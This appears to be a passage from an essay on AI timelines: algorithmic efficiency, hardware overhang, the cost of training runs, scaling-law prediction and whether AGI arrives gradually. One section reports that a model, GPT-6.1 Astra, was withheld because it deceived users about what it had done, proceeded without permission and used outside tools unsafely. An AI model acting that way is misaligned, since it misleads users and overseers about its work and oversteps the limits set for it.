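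A high rate of catching up suggests that the first system to reach a new ability uses far more compute than it needs. If the same is true of AGI, the first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a version from two or three years later. In that case, the brain's efficiency is a better guide to later AGIs than to the first, and the overhang would mostly appear after the first AGI existed.

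These rates come from kinds of AI that people already know how to build, so they may not apply to a different kind of algorithm. Forethought also reports that the compute needed to train image-recognition programs halved every 16 months, while for the game Dota it halved every 25 days over a short period. It adds that, across algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the families hardly improved on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

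### Ideas that show their value only on large machines

A small team could use an overhang only if its idea worked with little compute, or if somebody gave the team a lot of compute before the idea had shown much promise. Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether good ideas look good at small scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM by training models with up to 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

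The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to an early kind of transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352.

This pattern appears when errors fall with compute at different rates. Let C be the compute used in training. Suppose that the LSTM's avoidable error is a/Cᵅ and the transformer's is b/Cᵝ, where β is larger than α. To find how much compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C, we set the errors equal and solve. The LSTM needs

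(a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

so its disadvantage, which is this amount divided by C, grows in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). Since β/α is more than 1, the disadvantage has no limit in the formula. The formula may fail at scales that nobody has tested, and Gundlach and colleagues say their exact factors are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent.

Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same advantage at every scale. The advantages overlapped, so all the changes together gave a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of the gains they could explain at 2023 levels, measured on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought a factor of 20 over a decade, less than the factor of 32 from better hardware.

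This makes the large yearly rates less relevant to a team with a few chips. Somebody who took today's LLM algorithms back to 2012 would find a much smaller overhang than the factor of 22,000 suggests, because 2012 machines had too little computing power for most of the gain to appear.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that an algorithm could do worse than others on small machines but better on large ones. Suppose an algorithm is half as efficient as the usual method at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the usual method at 10¹⁶ FLOP and be 64 times as efficient at 10²². A researcher who tested it only at 10¹⁵ would probably reject it.

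If AGI depends on such an idea, a jump is more likely, since small experiments would give little warning. Developers would also be less likely to pay for the large run. If one did, the small tests would be a poor guide to the right settings, so the first full run would be less likely to succeed. The transformer, by contrast, was already better in small tests, so developers had good reason to keep building larger ones.

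Byrnes's scenario instead requires an algorithm that reaches human level on one gaming chip. The LLM results don't rule this out, because they come from a different kind of system, and the brain shows that very efficient learning is possible. But the most important known improvement to LLMs helped developers with large machines much more than those with small ones, so it is no precedent for an improvement that a hobbyist could use just as well.

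### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if it is no better than its rivals, and can lose because it doesn't suit them. An experiment tests an algorithm together with a machine, so it may fail because the two are poorly matched.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, including the method for adjusting a network's internal numbers. But neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that can be done at the same time, and ordinary processors did them one after another. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at doing many at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team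 did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

For decades, many researchers thought neural networks were a poor idea, partly because of the computers they had. This weakens the evidence from AI's long record of failure. Davidson's model counts each year without AGI as a failed trial, but in some of those years researchers were testing ideas on machines on which they could never have worked. One of those ideas might still work on a suitable computer.

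The hardware lottery also reduces the overhang for an unfamiliar algorithm. Today's AI chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. A brain-like algorithm might instead need many small, irregular calculations, and might use only a few per cent of a chip's speed. Chess shows a mild version of the problem. On a 1990s processor, the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to play equally well, and some old machines might not be able to run a large network at all. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that if AGI needs a new kind of chip, most existing compute will be useless for it, and factories will first have to make enough of the new chips.

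Bad settings can also make a good combination look bad. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, a newer one. Later work found only a very small difference when SGD had the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues still found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on more than 128 examples at a time.

If a new design failed its first full run, the fault could therefore lie in the idea, the size of the model, the settings or the chip. With spare compute, the team could try other sizes and settings, perhaps many times, but it could not test a chip that nobody had built yet. It might then drop a correct idea, and a later team with better hardware could succeed on its first run with much the same algorithm.

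## How many trials AI developers run before a model works

AI developers constantly try different model sizes and settings, mostly on models they never release. They don't publish how many of these training runs they do or how many fail. But journalists and documents for investors have revealed what a few companies spend on compute for research and development (R&D). If we subtract the cost of the *final training runs*, which produced the released models, we can see how much they spent on the rest of their R&D compute.

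### Where the research compute goes

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed this spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two companies' figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The table's last column shows how many more times each company could have paid for the same final runs with the rest of the money.

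| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Rest, as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |

Final runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

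The companies don't publish what a final run costs, so Denain and Wu mostly estimated it from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip per hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that training reaches. The usual chip in Denain and Wu's calculation has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With utilisation between 15% and 35% and a chip price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would have cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to get a range for each company.

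Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Denain and Wu put it at 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in the appendix, a difference that could change the estimated cost of this stage severalfold.

The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator, which may have been between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, since the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo.

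Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If the cost was spread over four years, training and research would total $7 billion, and final runs would account for about 7% of that.

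GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs. Epoch AI assumed that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute that year.

All these percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers fix a failed job or wait for the next one.

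The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, text that models generate for training other models, tests of new ideas, and models that are never released. We can't work out the number of experiments from the amount spent. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on this work in 2024, which would pay for 45,000 experiments at $100,000 each but only 90 at $50 million each.

The 10% figure also doesn't measure how often a full-scale run succeeds the first time. Epoch AI counts a run as final only if it produced a model that the company released, so a full-scale run that failed doesn't count as final. The figure would be about the same whether OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 successfully on the first attempt or after several expensive failures.

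Companies that follow a leader should need fewer trials, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with the Claude models to learn from them. Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives other cases of quick copying. In one, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The team that builds the first AGI will have nobody to copy, so it will probably need more trials than the second.

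### Predicting a large run from small ones

Many of the small experiments help developers decide whether a large run is worth paying for. In pre-training, LLM's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute increases:

L(C) = c + a/Cᵇ

Here C is the compute used in training, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are positive numbers that depend on the design. Developers train several small models, fit a, b and c to the results, and use the formula to predict the loss for a much larger C.

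Suppose developers train three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and get losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If they assume that each further tenfold increase will lower the loss by 80% as much as the one before, they can predict a loss of 1.52 for a model trained with a million units, 10,000 times the compute of their largest run so far.

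Small errors grow when we extend a curve this far. If the third loss had been 2.30 instead of 2.28, the same method would have predicted 1.68 for the large model. Developers therefore need more than three runs, and they must vary the model's size without changing anything else that matters.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve of this kind to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to accurately predict its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. They also used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve a set of programming problems. That worked well for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than they expected on the easiest group.

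The report also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a decision had been sensible given what was known at the time, regardless of whether luck made it turn out well or badly. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

Loss is easier to predict than ability partly because it is an average over a huge number of small predictions. A useful task, by contrast, may require many steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no progress until the model was very reliable at each step.

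Developers still use loss to track progress. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly review of AI news, OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its models after pre-training had improved over time, and proposed the measure as a way to monitor the pace of AI development. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

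But a growing share of training happens after pre-training. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no relationship for reinforcement learning (RL) as clean as the one for pre-training. Sutskever said that, judging by what people wrote online, developers were already using more compute for RL than for pre-training. If so, how a model turns out depends heavily on a stage whose results developers may find harder to predict.

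Small runs still make success on the first full run more likely, because developers can fix or abandon most bad designs before paying for a large model. They also make a sudden jump in capability less likely, at least from the point of view of people inside the company, who will already have seen weaker versions of the large model if the small ones predict it well.

### Large runs that fell short

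GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest training run of 2024, seems to have been a disappointment. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023. The model OpenAI later released as GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably still took more compute to develop in total than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

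Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies. Meta had planned to let anyone download it, but later reportedly discussed dropping it for a closed model.

Both runs produced models that worked. Unlike a rocket that misses its orbit, a large language model that falls short of its target may still be among the best in the world, and developers can use it to train other models. So if an AGI design fails its first full run, the result could easily be a fairly capable system, a weaker version of the AGI that followed.

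GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in September because of how it behaved in tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

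Neither problem was a lack of ability. An experienced team had made a new version of a model it had just released, which is about as favourable a case as there is, and the new version still wasn't fit to release. The team could not have predicted this from a low loss, because a model can predict text very well and still lie about what it has done.

OpenAI hoped to make later versions of GPT-6 by putting the same base model through more RL. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi judged in *AI #197* to be more intelligent but in many ways less useful. If GPT-6.2 came from that base model, pre-training worked the first time but post-training needed at least two attempts. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a model worked on its first full run.

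We can't calculate a failure rate from these three cases because nobody outside the companies knows how many other runs they stopped or models they quietly dropped.

### Whether the leading models have arrived gradually

The best-known models have improved fairly steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

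| Model | Date | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Progress has sped up, but without jumps close to the size that AI Impacts looked for. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra came in several steps, because other leading models came out in between. Even if a single release had brought the whole gain, it would have equaled about 15 months of progress at that rate, far short of the ten years needed for a moderate jump.

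Rival companies also tend to reach similar scores around the same time. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index. A company keeping a very powerful new idea secret would probably be further ahead.

A test called ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

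We can't express this rise in years of earlier progress because the score started so close to zero. But someone who followed only this test would have seen AI go from almost none of the available marks to more than half in six months, while the broader index rose at close to its usual rate.

In the 50-step task, a steady fall in errors can produce a sudden rise in completed tasks. Models that get each step right 90%, 97.6% and 99% of the time complete the whole task about 0.5%, 30% and 60% of the time. ARC Prize doesn't calculate its scores this way, and developers may also have worked harder on this kind of problem once the test existed. Still, if people judge AGI by one hard test, AGI could seem to arrive as suddenly as the first non-stop Atlantic flight.

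Claude Opus 5's July score shows that a weaker model could already do a good part of what GPT-6 Astra did less than two months later, so there was some warning but not much time to use it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for the same model, each from a different *harness*. A harness is the software that passes information from the environment to the model and carries out the model's moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats this as the fair figure for comparison. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed to manage its context, which is the material a model can refer to at any one time. The record of earlier moves grows during a long game, and a model that loses track of what it has learned has to discover it again. Better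 context management presumably helped GPT-6 Astra avoid this.

Neither score makes GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming otherwise. But a gain of 37 percentage points without further training suggests that a design should include the harness, which is the software around the trained model, as well as the model itself. Someone could test a model with a poor harness and conclude that the model had failed. A later team could get much more out of the same model by changing only the harness, which would cost far less than another training run.

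All this evidence comes from LLMs and systems built on them. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a different algorithm, the index could keep rising smoothly until a program unrelated to LLMs outperformed every system on it.

### A company that plans to skip the weaker products

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI describes itself as the first "straight-shot" laboratory, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to release no earlier products, so that commercial pressure wouldn't distract it.

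In the 2025 interview, Patel asked whether this was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding the competition to release products, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons why SSI might change course. Superintelligence could take a long time, and he thought it would be valuable for the best AI to be out in the world, because reading an essay about powerful AI can't compare with watching the AI do things.

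Over the previous year he had come to favour gradual release more, and he expected even a straight shot to include some of it. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AGI should be different.

Sutskever also doubted that the first superintelligence would be a finished product. He compared it to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. It would learn jobs by trial and error after release. Such a system might succeed on its first full run, but no one could tell until they had watched it learn over the following months.

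SSI can skip weaker products and still train hundreds of small models in private. Its staff would then see gradual progress where everyone else saw a jump. Most people would have the same lack of warning whether or not SSI had trained those smaller models. But SSI's private record would matter much more than its list of products in judging whether the design worked the first time.

Sutskever argued that testing a new idea doesn't need the largest computers. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current boom in neural networks, on two graphics chips. He recalled that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he guessed would equal about two modern ones. Patel replied that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute. He asked how SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then,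 would tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that larger companies spend much of their compute on serving customers and split their research among many projects, and that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas.

By July 2026, Sutskever wanted more compute. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and giving it access to chips that would increase its compute about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. This sounds much like the usual order of work, with two years of smaller experiments before a larger run. NVIDIA says it looked at the research before investing, but the announcement gave no results, so outsiders can't judge the research's quality.

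SSI may also be giving up its plan to release only one product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that an investor, Gavin Baker, expected SSI to launch its first language model within days. Globes also described speculation that the model could keep learning after training by changing its own weights. SSI didn't confirm any of this, and it seems not to have released a model by December. If SSI releases an early model, even the company most committed to going straight to superintelligence will have released a weaker version first.

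Other companies have taken up similar long-term research. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites an *Economist* report that counted 29 new AI research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Some may be trying ideas that the large companies ignore, and if one of those ideas worked, few outsiders would have expected it.

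### When AI systems run the experiments

AI systems now do a growing part of this research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A coding agent is an AI system that writes programs, runs them and acts on the results, so it can set up an experiment, watch for errors and start the next one.

How much AI agents increase the number of trials depends on what limited researchers before. Suppose a team has enough compute for 10,000 small experiments a year, but its members have time to design and study only 4,000. If agents let them handle 40,000, the team can still run only 10,000 with its compute. To run more, it has to buy chips or find smaller experiments that answer the same questions.

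Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's compute spending growth at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Much of this compute serves customers, but if research gets a constant share, a company can afford three or four times as many experiments of a given size each year than the year before, and more if chips get cheaper.

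The number of full-scale runs may hardly change. If developers make their largest models four times as expensive each year and their budgets grow at the same rate, they can afford the same number of runs. A run like GPT-4.5's also takes months, and an agent that writes code faster doesn't speed up the chips. Such agents would mainly let developers do many more small experiments before each large run, which should make the large run more likely to work the first time.

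A calendar year would then contain far more research. Davidson's central values give a 1 in 370 chance that AGI arrives in 2027 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. If AI systems did five ordinary years of research in 2027, and each of those years counted as a trial, the chance would be 5 in 374, or about 1.3%.

Some people now expect a much larger effect. Zvi reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in a share-sale document that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A November report by METR, which tests AI systems, on the speed of AI research led many forecasters to bring their dates forward, according to Zvi's *AI #194*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario. Christiano, who made the case for gradual progress in 2018, saw a "material risk" of AI taking over within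 6 to 12 months. Zvi thought people had changed their minds too much and told his readers to prepare for a mostly normal 2029 as well.

Christiano's warning fits his older view that progress would be gradual but fast. If agents let developers move from one model to the next in weeks, weaker versions of AGI could still come first, but people would have little time to study each one.

More trials also make AGI more likely to arrive soon without making any particular design more likely to work. Suppose each new design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an AGI. If developers test 500 designs a year, they have about a 5% chance of finding one that year. If they test 20,000, the chance is about 86%.
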